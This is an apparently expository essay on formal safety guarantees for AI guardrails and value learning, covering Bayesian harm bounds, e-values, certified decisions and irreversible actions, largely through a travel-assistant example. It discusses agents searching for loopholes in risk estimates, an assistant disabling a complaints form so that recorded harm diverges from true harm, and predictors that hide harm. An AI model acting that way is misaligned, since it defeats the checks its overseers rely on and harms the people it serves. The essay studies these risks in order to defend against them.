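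The guardrail can't detect when it has reached that point. Suppose that early on the true theory has a posterior of 10% and predicts harm with probability 30%, while a rival has a posterior of 80% and predicts harm with probability 5%. Multiplying posterior by harm probability gives 0.03 for the true theory and 0.04 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's 5%, a sixth of the true figure. The theorem doesn't limit how likely such mistakes are before that point.

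### Two bounds for dependent data

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its choices affect what it observes. The true theory's posterior probability may then never approach 1. But Ville's inequality ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this posterior never falls below δ·w, where w is the true theory's prior probability.

Bengio and colleagues show that this limit is essentially the best possible. In their example, the true theory gives the first observation probability δ, a rival theory gives it probability 1, and both give the same probabilities to all later observations. With δ = 0.01 and w = 1/1,000, the true theory's posterior drops to about 1 in 100,000 and stays there.

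The weak bound follows directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest (posterior · predicted harm) / (δ·w).

The true theory is one of those compared, so the highest product is at least the true theory's posterior times the true probability of harm. That posterior is at least δ·w, so the true probability of harm is at most the highest product divided by δ·w. With the same numbers, this bound is 100,000 times the highest product, so it is informative only if every theory's product is below 1 in 100,000.

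The strong bound considers only a top set of theories, selected by the cautious imitator's rule with threshold α. If α is below δ·w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest predicted harm in the top set.

For a prior of 1/1,000 and δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.01/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The following made-up example compares the rules on a single action:

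| Theory | Posterior | Predicted harm | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 90% | 0.1% | 0.00090 |
| Second | 9.9% | 1% | 0.00099 |
| Third | 0.1% | 60% | 0.00060 |

| Rule | Resulting estimate of harm |
| --- | --- |
| Average weighted by posterior | 0.25% |
| Theory with the highest product | 1% |
| Weak bound | 9,900% |
| Top set with α just below 1 in 100,000 | 60% |
| Top set with α = 1% | 1% |

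If the guardrail blocks actions whose estimated probability of harm is above 5%, the weak bound blocks this action, but it would block almost any action. The small top set at α = 1% leaves out the third theory, so the guardrail permits the action. If the third theory is true, this is a wrongful elimination, and the actual probability of harm is 60 times the guardrail's estimate.

As with the imitator, the designers have to choose α without knowing the prior of the true theory. If that prior is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, an α of 1 in 100,000 gives no guarantee. Comparing each theory's posterior with its own prior, as the travel assistant does, would avoid this problem, but Bengio and colleagues don't propose it.

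The drawback of the other rule is that it can keep infinitely many theories, including, for every untried action, an extremely improbable one that predicts disaster. The guardrail would then block every untried action. A top set, by contrast, is always finite. For example, if the most probable theory has a posterior probability of 1/2, a top set with α = 1/100,000 contains at most about 69,000 theories.

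Both bounds limit the risk of each action separately. If the guardrail permits T actions, each with estimated harm of at most C, the total probability of harm is at most δ + T·C, because the true theory is missing at some point with probability at most δ, and otherwise each action adds at most C. (This sum is derived here.) A company that wants a total risk of at most 5% over 1,000 actions, with δ = 1%, needs a C of at most 0.004%.

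### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested four guardrails in a simulated game with ten options, called arms, and at most 25 steps per episode. Each arm has a known list of ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden vector determines which features are worth a point. Each of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible vectors is a theory, and all have the same prior. An arm's average reward is its total number of points, and individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent updates its beliefs after every reward and tends to choose arms from which it expects high rewards.

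If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about 4, which is the best arm's mean reward averaged over many random games. Pulling an arm that averages 4 therefore causes an explosion about half the time, compared with about 15% of the time for an arm that averages 3 and about 2% for one that averages 2. The game is meant to resemble cases where profit conflicts with safety.

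The "cheating" guardrail knows the true vector. The others use the posterior average, the theory with the highest product, or the top set. Each guardrail blocks arms whose estimated harm exceeds a limit C, and the episode ends if it blocks all ten. Over 10,000 episodes, the results were:

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating | Near zero at small C, high at C = 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
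| Posterior average | Zero at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with cheating |
| Top set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, but early deaths start to reduce it at C = 10% |
| Top set, middling α | Closer to the posterior average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Closer to the posterior average, sometimes lower and sometimes higher |
| Top set, α near 0 | Few | Little |
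| Highest product | Few | Little |

Even the cheating guardrail can't prevent deaths when C is 10%, because it permits arms that average 2. An agent that chose such an arm at all 25 steps would die about 40% of the time.

The top set performs badly with a large α partly because it starts too small. Before the first reward, all 1,024 vectors are equally probable, so an arbitrary tie-break decides which 1/α vectors the rule keeps. With α = 0.1, it keeps only ten. The theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024, and for δ = 1% it requires α below about 1/100,000.

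How much reward an agent gains by taking risks also depends on how the game defines harm. The first version of the paper (August 2024) set the explosion threshold at the best arm's average reward in each game. With that threshold, high values of α led to early deaths and little reward.

A separate test measured how often the top set's highest prediction was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, without blocking or explosions. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is about 90% for α = 1/10,000 and below zero for α = 1%. The measured frequency was well above this minimum for larger values of α.

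However, for actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%, top sets with a large α usually underestimated the harm. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions. So a guardrail can have a good average record and still usually underestimate the harm of the actions it most needs to block.

### Overcaution and approximation error

With a small α, the guardrail prevents deaths mainly by blocking almost every action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

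One example is the doomsday twin that predicts disaster after the travel assistant's first train booking. The guardrail blocks the booking, so the assistant never gets evidence against this theory. If the theory's posterior is 0.1%, the designers have to raise α above roughly 0.1% to permit the booking. At δ = 1%, the guarantee would then hold only if the true theory had a prior above 10%.

Asking the person whether booking a train is harmful could also help. If 70% of answers are right, about 14 answers would reduce the theory's posterior probability from 0.1% to 1 in 100,000.

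Another possible remedy is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a Bayesian agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when optimising looks risky. The agent's average shortfall per step, compared with its best mentor, tends to zero. Its own optimising policy doesn't trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so. Finding a version that a computer could run remains future work.

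Approximation error is another obstacle. A computer can calculate exact posteriors for 1,024 vectors, but a realistic system would need a neural network to estimate them. The strong bound depends on very small probabilities, so estimating the true theory's posterior as 0.000002 instead of 0.00002 could exclude that theory. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the top set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

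The agent may also find loopholes in the risk estimates. For example, if the guardrail wrongly permits one in 1,000 dangerous actions at random, an agent that keeps proposing new variants will get one through after 1,000 attempts on average. A low error rate on ordinary proposals therefore gives little protection against an agent that searches for errors.

Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), argues that more computing power can bring such estimates closer to the exact posterior without more data, so safety could improve as computing power grows. But more computing power can't add a missing theory or distinguish theories that fit the data equally well. The forum post *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*, by a co-author of the paper of the same name, agrees that obtaining accurate posteriors is the hard part, and describes the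 goal as "a safety case involving proofs" instead of a formal proof of safety.

### True harm and recorded harm

No amount of data can distinguish between some theories. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when the system records harm. As long as the records are correct, the two theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, and careful record-keeping doesn't favor the theory of true harm.

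For the travel assistant, the theories might be "a booking is harmful if the customer regrets it" and "a booking is harmful if the customer files a complaint". An assistant that disables the complaints form would cause no harm under the second theory. If α is small enough, the top set probably contains both theories until the records first fail. If disabling the form counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to disable it.

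The guardrail may not block later attempts, because once the records are wrong, the data favour the theory of recorded harm. Suppose the two theories start out equally probable, and a missing complaint after a harmful booking has a probability of 1% under the theory of true harm and 100% under the theory of recorded harm. After three such bookings, the theory of true harm has a posterior probability of about one in a million. A top set with α = 1/100,000 would then exclude that theory, even though it describes what the customers want.

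### When the list doesn't contain the true theory

A 2026 critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, accepts the theorems but argues that nobody can independently check their main assumption. To know that the list contains the true theory, the developers would have to verify that the system's model of the world is adequate. The critique considers this a restatement of the safety problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. It adds that if the assumption fails, the bound does not provide even an approximate guarantee.

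This last point is slightly too strong. Suppose no theory is exactly right, but one with prior w gives every possible record of observations at least a tenth of its real probability. The same proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of this theory never falls below δ·w/10. Making α ten times smaller therefore keeps the theory from being ruled out, and the guardrail remains safe if the theory doesn't underestimate harm.

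But small errors accumulate over a long record. If the theory's probability for each observation is 1% too low, its probability for a record of 1,000 observations is about 23,000 times too low, and α has to be smaller by the same factor. This is a reason to doubt that a nearly correct theory would be enough for a system that runs for a long time.

Bengio and colleagues point out that if the true theory isn't among those considered, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it, given independent data. Decisions based on the posterior can still be unstable. In their example, a coin is fair, but the only theories with positive priors predict heads with probability p or 1 − p. Each theory's posterior comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. If one theory predicts a 90% chance of harm from some action and the other predicts 1%, a guardrail with a limit of 5% would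 keep switching between blocking and permitting it.

The critique also notes that the proofs require a countable list of theories. If a theory can contain any real number between 0 and 1, such as the exact probability of an accident, a continuous prior gives each particular number a probability of zero. The prior of the truth is then zero, so no positive α can be below δ times that prior. The developers can use a finite grid instead, but then the true number may fall between two grid points.

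The critique's final objection is that the guardrail requires harm to be a well-defined event in every theory. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn a natural-language description of harm into such an event. They suggest learning a distribution over possible formal interpretations, so that the guardrail can account for several meanings.

### LawZero's later guardrail

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, has developed the guardrail idea further. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that estimates the probabilities of statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X is true". This distinction could help the system separate true harm from recorded harm if it learns the intended meaning of both kinds of statement. The paper treats that condition as an assumption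 for developers to test.

The new guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. It uses the posterior average, not the most cautious plausible theory. In the example with three theories, the average probability of harm was 0.25%. If withholding the answer carries a 0.1% risk, releasing it raises the log-odds by about 0.9. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would therefore allow the answer, even though the third theory predicts a 60% chance of harm.

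The paper's main theorem addresses another danger, that training might produce a predictor which systematically hides harm. It limits the probability of this to

C_bad · R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with similar training losses, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Training must never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it gives dangerous predictors no direct advantage.

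Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. They give the example of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users through 100 critical replies each. If the guardrail wrongly approved each reply independently with probability 1%, it would approve all 10,000 with probability 10^−20,000. This number is only an illustration, since errors with a common cause can be far more likely to occur together. Researchers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

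The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data. If the true theory of harm has a very low posterior, an honest predictor can report a low average risk and still permit a disaster. Developers can add a safety margin for approximation error. For example, if estimates are within two percentage points of the exact posterior, blocking everything above 3% keeps the posterior risk of permitted answers at or below 5%. But the margin doesn't help if the exact posterior is misleading.

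Small risks can also add up over many answers. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and these increases add, the odds of harm grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore also assume that the guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable when its probabilities are exact. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among a limited number of answers, much as Bonferroni's correction divides δ among tests.

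In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says it wants to use the predictor to monitor other AI systems and block harmful actions. The safety case covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse or the larger agents that developers might build around it.

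## Weighting every candidate instead of eliminating any

An assistant that discards candidates at an e-value of 20 takes full account of a candidate at 19.9 and ignores one at 20.1. It can avoid this jump by never discarding anything. Grünwald proposes weighting each candidate by 1 divided by its e-value, and calls these weights the e-posterior. If L_i(a) is the loss from action a when candidate i is true, and E_i is the e-value against that candidate, the bound for the action is

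R(a) = max over all i of L_i(a) / E_i.

The system picks the action with the smallest R(a). Evidence against a candidate shrinks its losses but never removes them. Before any answers arrive, every e-value is 1, so the rule is a worst-case choice over the whole list.

### Three rules and three bookings

Take the earlier run of ten answers, leave out "few changes", and give the other three candidates a prior of 1/3 each. With the prior divided by the posterior as the e-value, the weight is the posterior divided by the prior:

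| Candidate | Matches out of 10 | Posterior | E-value | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants a night's sleep | 8 | 83.5% | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| Wants a short journey | 6 | 15.3% | 2.17 | 0.46 |
| Wants a low price | 3 | 1.2% | 27.6 | 0.036 |

The weights can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities. At δ = 0.05, an elimination rule discards "low price" and keeps the other two candidates.

The assistant can now book one of three trips. Each made-up loss is the amount in euros that the person would pay to avoid that trip if the candidate were true:

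| Trip | Sleep | Short journey | Low price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night train, private cabin | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Business-class flight | 20 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Morning train | 15 | 60 | 50 |

Each rule books a different trip:

| Trip | Posterior expected loss | Worst loss in the surviving set | Largest weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night train, private cabin | **19** | 100 | 46 |
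| Business-class flight | 54 | **20** | 109 |
| Morning train | 22 | 60 | **38** |

Minimising expected loss selects the night train, which is ideal under the most probable candidate. The worst-case rule selects the flight because "low price" is no longer in the set, so the calculation leaves out the 3,000 euros. Under the e-posterior, "low price" still has a weight of 0.036, which reduces the 3,000 euros to 109, enough to reject the flight.

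### What the guarantee covers

Let L be the loss from the chosen action under the true objective, and R the bound for that action. Grünwald proves that

expected value of L / R ≤ 1,

where the average is over the answers the person might have given, and 0/0 counts as 0. The proof takes one line. R is at least the true objective's loss divided by its e-value E, so L/R is at most E, and E has an expected value of at most 1. The result needs the true objective to be on the list and the human model to be right. By Markov's inequality, the loss exceeds 20 times the bound with probability at most 5%.

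A bad prior makes the bound loose, not wrong. Suppose the assistant had given "sleep" a prior of only 1% and split the rest equally between the other two. The bound for the morning train would rise from 38 to 139 euros and would still be valid. The assistant would also still book the morning train, because changing the prior multiplies every bound by the same factor. (Grünwald doesn't discuss value learning; the travel figures apply his rule.)

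Grünwald writes that the guarantee may give "a weaker inference than one would really like to see", and he considers this the main open problem of the work. The weakness is that the guarantee limits the average ratio of loss to bound, not the average loss. Suppose that in 99 runs out of 100 the bound is 1 euro and the loss is zero, and in the remaining run the bound is 1,000 euros and the loss is 100,000. The average ratio is exactly 1, which the guarantee permits, but the average loss is 1,000 euros and the average bound is about 11. If the bound is the same for all data, this can't happen, because the expected loss is then at most the bound.

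The weights of well-supported candidates can also make the bound needlessly high. An e-value below 1 is weaker evidence against a candidate than the constant 1, which needs no data. Grünwald therefore considers capping every weight at 1. The capped bound may be invalid, but doubling it always gives a valid bound. With well-chosen e-values, the bound can be not much higher than a Bayesian one. For estimating the mean of normally distributed data with a sample size known in advance, his bound on the squared error is only 1.45 times the usual Bayesian figure.

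### Losses chosen after the data

The e-values don't depend on the losses, so the same e-value limits L/R for every loss function at once. The guarantee therefore holds even if someone chooses the loss after seeing the answers, and even if they choose it to try to break the guarantee.

P-values don't allow this. Suppose the assistant spends more of the person's money the stronger the evidence against "low price". If the person does want a low price, it wastes 20 euros after rejecting at the 5% level, 100 euros at the 1% level and 1,000 euros at the 0.1% level. With any one level fixed in advance, the expected waste is at most 1 euro. If the assistant uses the strictest level that the p-value happens to reach, the expected waste can be

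0.04 · 20 + 0.009 · 100 + 0.001 · 1,000 = 2.70 euros.

An assistant that never risks more euros than the e-value has an expected waste of at most 1 euro. Ramdas and Wang draw the same distinction for decisions in general, where only e-values keep the risk guarantee when the decision problem depends on the data, and p-values don't.

In Grünwald's example, officials plan to vaccinate everyone over 60 if a trial shows that a vaccine works. The evidence turns out so strong, and the virus so infectious, that they consider vaccinating all adults, which multiplies the stakes by some factor B. A risk checker can set a ceiling before the trial and permit any B for which B · R stays below it. The expected loss is then at most the ceiling, however the officials choose B. Similarly, with a ceiling of 200 euros, the travel assistant could book the morning train for five people with the same preferences,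 since 5 · 38 is 190. But the ceiling has to apply whatever the data turn out to be, so the assistant can't introduce it only after seeing a favourable bound.

In *Axioms for validity*, Koning (2026) generalises the error rate to tests whose level depends on the data by limiting an average ratio. The ratio is the false-rejection probability at the chosen level divided by that level, and its expected value must be at most 1. Koning derives this limit as the only criterion that meets three conditions. Validity must depend only on how often each decision occurs, and it must agree with the ordinary definition when the level is fixed. When the choice between tests is independent of the data, choosing among valid tests must give a valid test, and choosing among invalid tests must give an invalid one.

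P-values violate the last condition. Koning constructs two invalid p-values, one of which is below 0.01 twice as often as it should be, and shows that choosing between them by coin toss gives a valid one. Someone who finds this acceptable has less reason to prefer e-values. Koning also extends the argument from tests to arbitrary decisions. This version replaces the link to ordinary tests with a condition that rare good behaviour can't compensate for almost certain invalidity. Validity then always means keeping some expected nonnegative loss within a limit.

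### Certified decisions

A worst-case choice over a surviving set also guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the loss is at most the worst loss in the set. In *Certified Decisions* (2025, revised October 2026), Andrews and Chen call any action with such a bound a certified decision. They prove that for every certified decision, however it was produced, a worst-case choice over some confidence set does at least as well.

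The proof works backwards from the bound. Given an action and its bound, collect all the candidates under which the action's loss is within the bound. The true objective is one of them with probability at least 1 − δ, so the collection is a confidence set. The original action's worst loss over this set is no higher than the original bound, and the worst-case choice can only lower it. (If no action attains the minimum exactly, one can get as close as one likes.)

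Suppose another method books the night train and guarantees a loss of at most 100 euros. The candidates compatible with that guarantee are "sleep" and "short journey". The option with the smallest worst-case loss over those two is the business-class flight, which lowers the guaranteed limit to 20 euros. But if the person wants a low price, switching from the train to the flight raises the loss from 300 euros to 3,000.

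As this example shows, error control is "principled" caution in the sense that a system whose goal is the lowest bound that holds with probability 1 − δ loses nothing by acting on the worst case over a confidence set. The theorem doesn't justify adopting that goal or determine which confidence set to use. Even an assistant that ignores all answers, discards all candidates 5% of the time and otherwise keeps them all has a valid 95% guarantee.

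*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) contains an earlier, parallel result for sets that predict an outcome, such as a patient's diagnosis. The result applies to people who judge an action by the utility they can count on with high probability and don't care how bad the remaining cases are. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) present the same argument.

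Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider people who care about expected loss instead. If all one knows is that the outcome lies in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest possible expected loss is

worst loss inside + δ · (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. Applied by analogy to the three trips at δ = 0.05, this gives 110 euros for the night train, 169 for the flight and 60 for the morning train. The penalty is enough to change the booking from the flight to the morning train, which the e-posterior also chose. In Wang and Dobriban's tests on medical diagnosis and safety-critical decisions, their method made fewer critical mistakes than the pure worst-case rule, especially when errors outside the set were costly.

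Andrews and Chen prove a parallel theorem for e-values. If an action and its bound satisfy Grünwald's guarantee, some e-posterior choice has a bound at least as low. The ratio L/R is an e-value, so the required weights can be built from it. Losses must be nonnegative but can be unbounded above.

The missing upper limit matters when a safe alternative exists. Suppose the assistant can hand the booking to a human agent at a cost of 50 euros, and acts alone only when its own bound is 50 or less. Andrews and Chen's results then give these limits on the expected loss:

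| Highest possible loss | With a 95% bound | With an e-value bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 euros | 198 euros | 100 euros |
| 1,000,000 euros | 50,048 euros | 100 euros |

The assistant can incur the highest possible loss in 5% of cases under a 95% bound. With an e-value bound, a huge loss under any candidate raises R unless the evidence against that candidate is correspondingly strong, and the assistant hands over more bookings when R rises.

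### Choosing between AI models

Andrews and Chen apply both kinds of bound to routing, which means deciding which language model should answer a user's query. They use scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The scores are estimates with known standard errors, which they treat as independent. On this scale, a model that leads by 4 points should win 50.6% of comparisons.

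With data from 24 August 2026, every method chose Claude Fable among all 394 models and Kimi K3 among the 218 non-proprietary ones. The guaranteed scores differed by at most 4 points between methods, roughly the gap between Claude Fable and the runner-up.

The choice of method mattered more once the analysis included prices. Andrews and Chen estimated from market shares that users will pay about $9.24 more per million tokens for 100 extra points. GLM 5.3 then had the highest estimated value among non-proprietary models, but the estimate had a large standard error. Methods that maximise the guaranteed value selected Mimo 2.5 instead, and guaranteed a higher value for it than the other methods could for GLM 5.3.

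Scores have no natural upper limit, so for the e-value version the loss is regret, the shortfall from the best available model:

| Models | Choice | 95% bound on regret | E-value bound on regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Claude Fable | 20.5 | 7.3 |
| Non-proprietary | Kimi K3 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| All, after price | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Non-proprietary, after price | GLM 5.3 | 22.5 | 13.7 |

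The e-value bounds mean something different from the other bounds, even though they look much better. For Claude Fable, the e-value guarantee alone gives only a 95% limit of 20 · 7.3 = 146 points. The exercise also can't show how often either kind of bound fails, because nobody knows the models' true scores.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian can reply that there is no need to eliminate candidates or choose an error rate δ. Given a prior that one believes, the action with the lowest posterior expected loss is the best choice on average, and finding it doesn't require an error rate. If losing the true objective would be a disaster, the losses already reflect that. On this view, choosing δ only adds an arbitrary threshold, and discarding candidates throws away information.

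A Bayesian also doesn't need e-values to handle losses chosen after the data. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimising posterior expected loss under whatever loss turns up also minimises the overall average loss, because it gives the best action for each possible set of answers separately. A Bayesian who wants to limit the harm from false rejections, averaged over the prior, can do so by suitably increasing the loss assigned to them.

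The objection is strongest when the prior is based on real knowledge. Suppose a company's records show that only one customer in 1,000 wants a low price, and the rest divide equally between the other two objectives. For a new customer who has answered no questions, the expected loss is 18 euros for the business-class flight and 37.5 euros for the morning train. Under the e-posterior rule, the company would book the morning train because all the weights are still 1. It would lose nearly 20 euros more per customer, on average, than if it used its records.

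Grünwald accepts that someone who fully believes the prior should use it. But people nearly always use convenient priors that don't express their beliefs, for lack of time, computing power or imagination. If the one-in-1,000 figure was only a guess, and 10% of customers actually want a low price, the flight costs about 314 euros on average instead of the expected 18, while the morning train costs 39. In this example, ignoring a good prior therefore costs much less than trusting a bad one.

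Even a standard "neutral" prior can mislead when the stakes depend on the data. In another of Grünwald's examples, an analyst estimates the mean of normally distributed data with a flat prior, and the importance of the estimate equals the number of observations n. The posterior variance is 1/n, so the analyst always expects a weighted squared error of 1. An adversary who knows the true mean can stop the data collection when the weighted error reaches 100, which is certain to happen eventually. The e-posterior guarantee still holds if the weights come from e-processes.

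Chugg and colleagues point out that the Bayesian approach can't guarantee an error rate that holds whatever the prior. This is a serious drawback for value learning, because it is hard to see what would justify a precise prior over 1,000 possible accounts of what someone wants. However, the e-posterior removes only the dependence on the prior. Grünwald still assumes that the statistical model is correct, and a designer who can't defend a prior over objectives may be equally unable to defend the model of the human.

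### When one extreme candidate dictates the choice

A further objection to every rule that takes a maximum over candidates is that one candidate, however implausible, can block an action by assigning it an enormous loss. In a worst-case choice, a surviving candidate with an e-value of 19 has as much influence as the best-supported one.

Under the e-posterior, evidence reduces this influence gradually. The e-value has to reach 20,000 to shrink a loss of a million euros to 50. A bet on the true objective reaches that value after about 29 discriminating answers, compared with about nine for an elimination threshold of 20. Making the loss another million times larger adds only about 41 answers, because the e-value grows exponentially. The scale of the losses also matters, because multiplying one candidate's losses by 1,000 has the same effect as removing about 20 answers against it.

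No amount of data helps if the extreme candidate predicts the same answers as the true objective. The same problem made Bengio and colleagues' guardrail overcautious. The designers also can't reduce such a candidate's weight in advance, because without evidence the e-value can't exceed 1, so the weight can't be below 1. A Bayesian can give the candidate a prior of one in a billion, which turns a million-euro loss into a tenth of a cent. But expected loss has the same weakness if the list includes candidates whose losses grow faster than their priors shrink.

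Using regret instead of loss, as Regan and Boutilier prefer, removes some of the problem, because a candidate that rates every trip as a million-euro disaster assigns little regret to any of them. But a candidate that rates only the morning train as such a disaster still assigns it a regret of nearly a million euros. Andrews and Chen's theorems cover both regret and loss, and in the three-trip example each rule books the same trip with either measure.

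Limiting every candidate's losses to a common range, such as 0 to 1, prevents any candidate from dominating just because its losses are large, but it also hides real differences in severity. If a traveller has a heart condition that makes flying dangerous, the true objective assigns flying an extreme loss, which the common range would understate.

The assistant could also combine the two approaches by discarding candidates whose e-value reaches 1/δ and weighting the rest. The proof of Grünwald's guarantee still works whenever the true objective survives, so the guarantee holds if one leaves out the runs in which the true objective is discarded, which have probability at most δ. Combining the approaches removes a refuted extreme candidate sooner, but leaves the assistant unprotected if that candidate was right.

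## Eliminations and actions that cannot be undone

An assistant can permanently delete a candidate objective or take an action that destroys what is valuable under that objective. If it keeps a record of discarded candidates, it can restore one it deleted by mistake, but it can't use the record to undo the action.

Suppose the travel assistant's owner has a lifetime pass for sleeper trains, which the railway no longer sells. The pass is worth 10,000 euros to an owner who wants a night's sleep and nothing to an owner with any other objective. A collector offers 100 euros for it. This owner does want a night's sleep, but the first few answers happen to favour "short journey". The table shows an invented run of questions on which the two candidates disagree, with δ = 0.05:

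| Answers so far | Matches for "sleep" | Matches for "short journey" | E-value against "sleep" | "Sleep" in the set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 29.6 | No |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 12.7 | Only with readmission |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | Only with readmission |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.03 | Only with readmission |

If the assistant deletes candidates permanently, it may book overnight flights for this owner for years. If it keeps scoring discarded candidates, as the wind-gust study did with forecasting methods, it readmits "sleep" after the seventh answer, and the owner has perhaps one bad night. But if the assistant sold the pass after the sixth answer, it readmits "sleep" too late to get the pass back.

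Readmission doesn't weaken the guarantee, because Ville's inequality already limits the probability that the e-value ever reaches 20. Readmission also makes most errors brief. Each answer raises the rival's lead with probability 0.3 and lowers it with probability 0.7. Once the lead reaches four, the average number of answers that leave it at four or more is only 4.4, counting the one that took it there. But the assistant must keep asking questions that separate the candidates, or a discarded candidate's score will never recover.

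### How strict δ should be before an irreversible action

The e-value doesn't depend on how the assistant uses it, so each action can have its own threshold. The assistant might ignore "sleep" when booking a refundable ticket but still consider it before selling the pass.

Suppose an action gains g if a candidate is false and loses L if it is true. The assistant acts only when the e-value against the candidate reaches L/g, which means setting δ = g/L. If the candidate is true, the assistant acts with probability at most g/L, so its average loss is at most (g/L) · L = g, the amount the action could have gained. For the pass, g is 100 euros and L is 9,900, so δ should be at most about 1%. This rule follows directly from the guarantee, though it does not appear in any of the works discussed here.

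A Bayesian calculation gives the same threshold if the candidate and its rival start out equally probable. The odds that the candidate is true are then 1 divided by the e-value, and the sale breaks even when those odds are g/L. If the candidate's prior odds were 1 to 999, the sale would be justified before the first answer, but only for someone who trusts that prior.

Raising the stakes costs few extra answers. The assistant needs ln(L/g) nats of evidence, and each discriminating answer gives about 0.34 on average when it bets on the right rival:

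| L/g | Largest δ | Lead the rival needs | Average answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5% | 4 | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 6 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 14 | 35 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000001% | 22 | 55 |

Each thousandfold increase in the stakes adds about 20 answers.

When questions are cheap, δ should be well below g/L. If each answer costs c euros of the owner's time and the two candidates start out equally probable, a δ of about 3c/L minimizes the sum of expected loss and questioning cost. For the pass, at one euro per answer, this is 0.03%. Lowering δ from 1% to 0.03% adds about ten answers to the number needed to rule out a false candidate, but reduces the average loss when the candidate is true from about 100 euros to 3.

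The rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether an action is irreversible. A partial refund, for example, makes L smaller. This helps because the term "irreversible" is vague. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates a similar threshold for a robot that can ask a person one question before attempting a repair. A correct repair has a loss of 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and asking adds 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. The robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. The threshold rises to 82% if asking adds only 1, and if it adds 10, the robot should never ask.

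However, the robot can ask only one question, so it can't become much more cautious as the stakes rise. Even if a wrong repair caused a loss of a million units, under the same formula the robot would stop asking once its diagnosis was 94% likely to be right, because it follows the person's answer and one answer in 20 is wrong. The travel assistant can become more cautious because it adds up many answers.

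Language models may not follow such thresholds on their own. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), models could consult a source of help for a score penalty. At the highest penalty, consulting guaranteed a lower score than answering alone, but 16 of 46 models consulted it more than half the time (the lower bounds of their 95% confidence intervals were above 50%). Introducing a small penalty raised the rate of asking by 12 to 14 percentage points in four models. A designer who wants a model's questions to depend on the stakes may therefore have to calculate the threshold outside the model.

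### When more answers do not make the action safe

The figure of 20 extra answers holds only if each answer is informative. If the owner picks the preferred option only 55% of the time, each answer gives 0.02 nats, and a thousandfold increase in the stakes requires about 344 extra answers. If the candidates agree on every question the assistant can safely ask, no number of answers is enough.

The assistant might then have to act to learn the truth. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which before acting, so no learning rule can guarantee a good result.

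In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent with a safe alternative but nobody to ask. In each round, it sees a situation and either follows an existing policy or abstains, which earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is good in familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most K per unit of distance from them.

Suppose all T situations lie at distance T. The policy might earn 1 in all of them, or 1 − KT. Until the agent tries it, both possibilities fit the data equally well. One attempt loses KT − 1 if the policy is bad, while never trying gives up T if the policy is good. Neither choice guarantees that the agent's average loss per round will shrink to zero.

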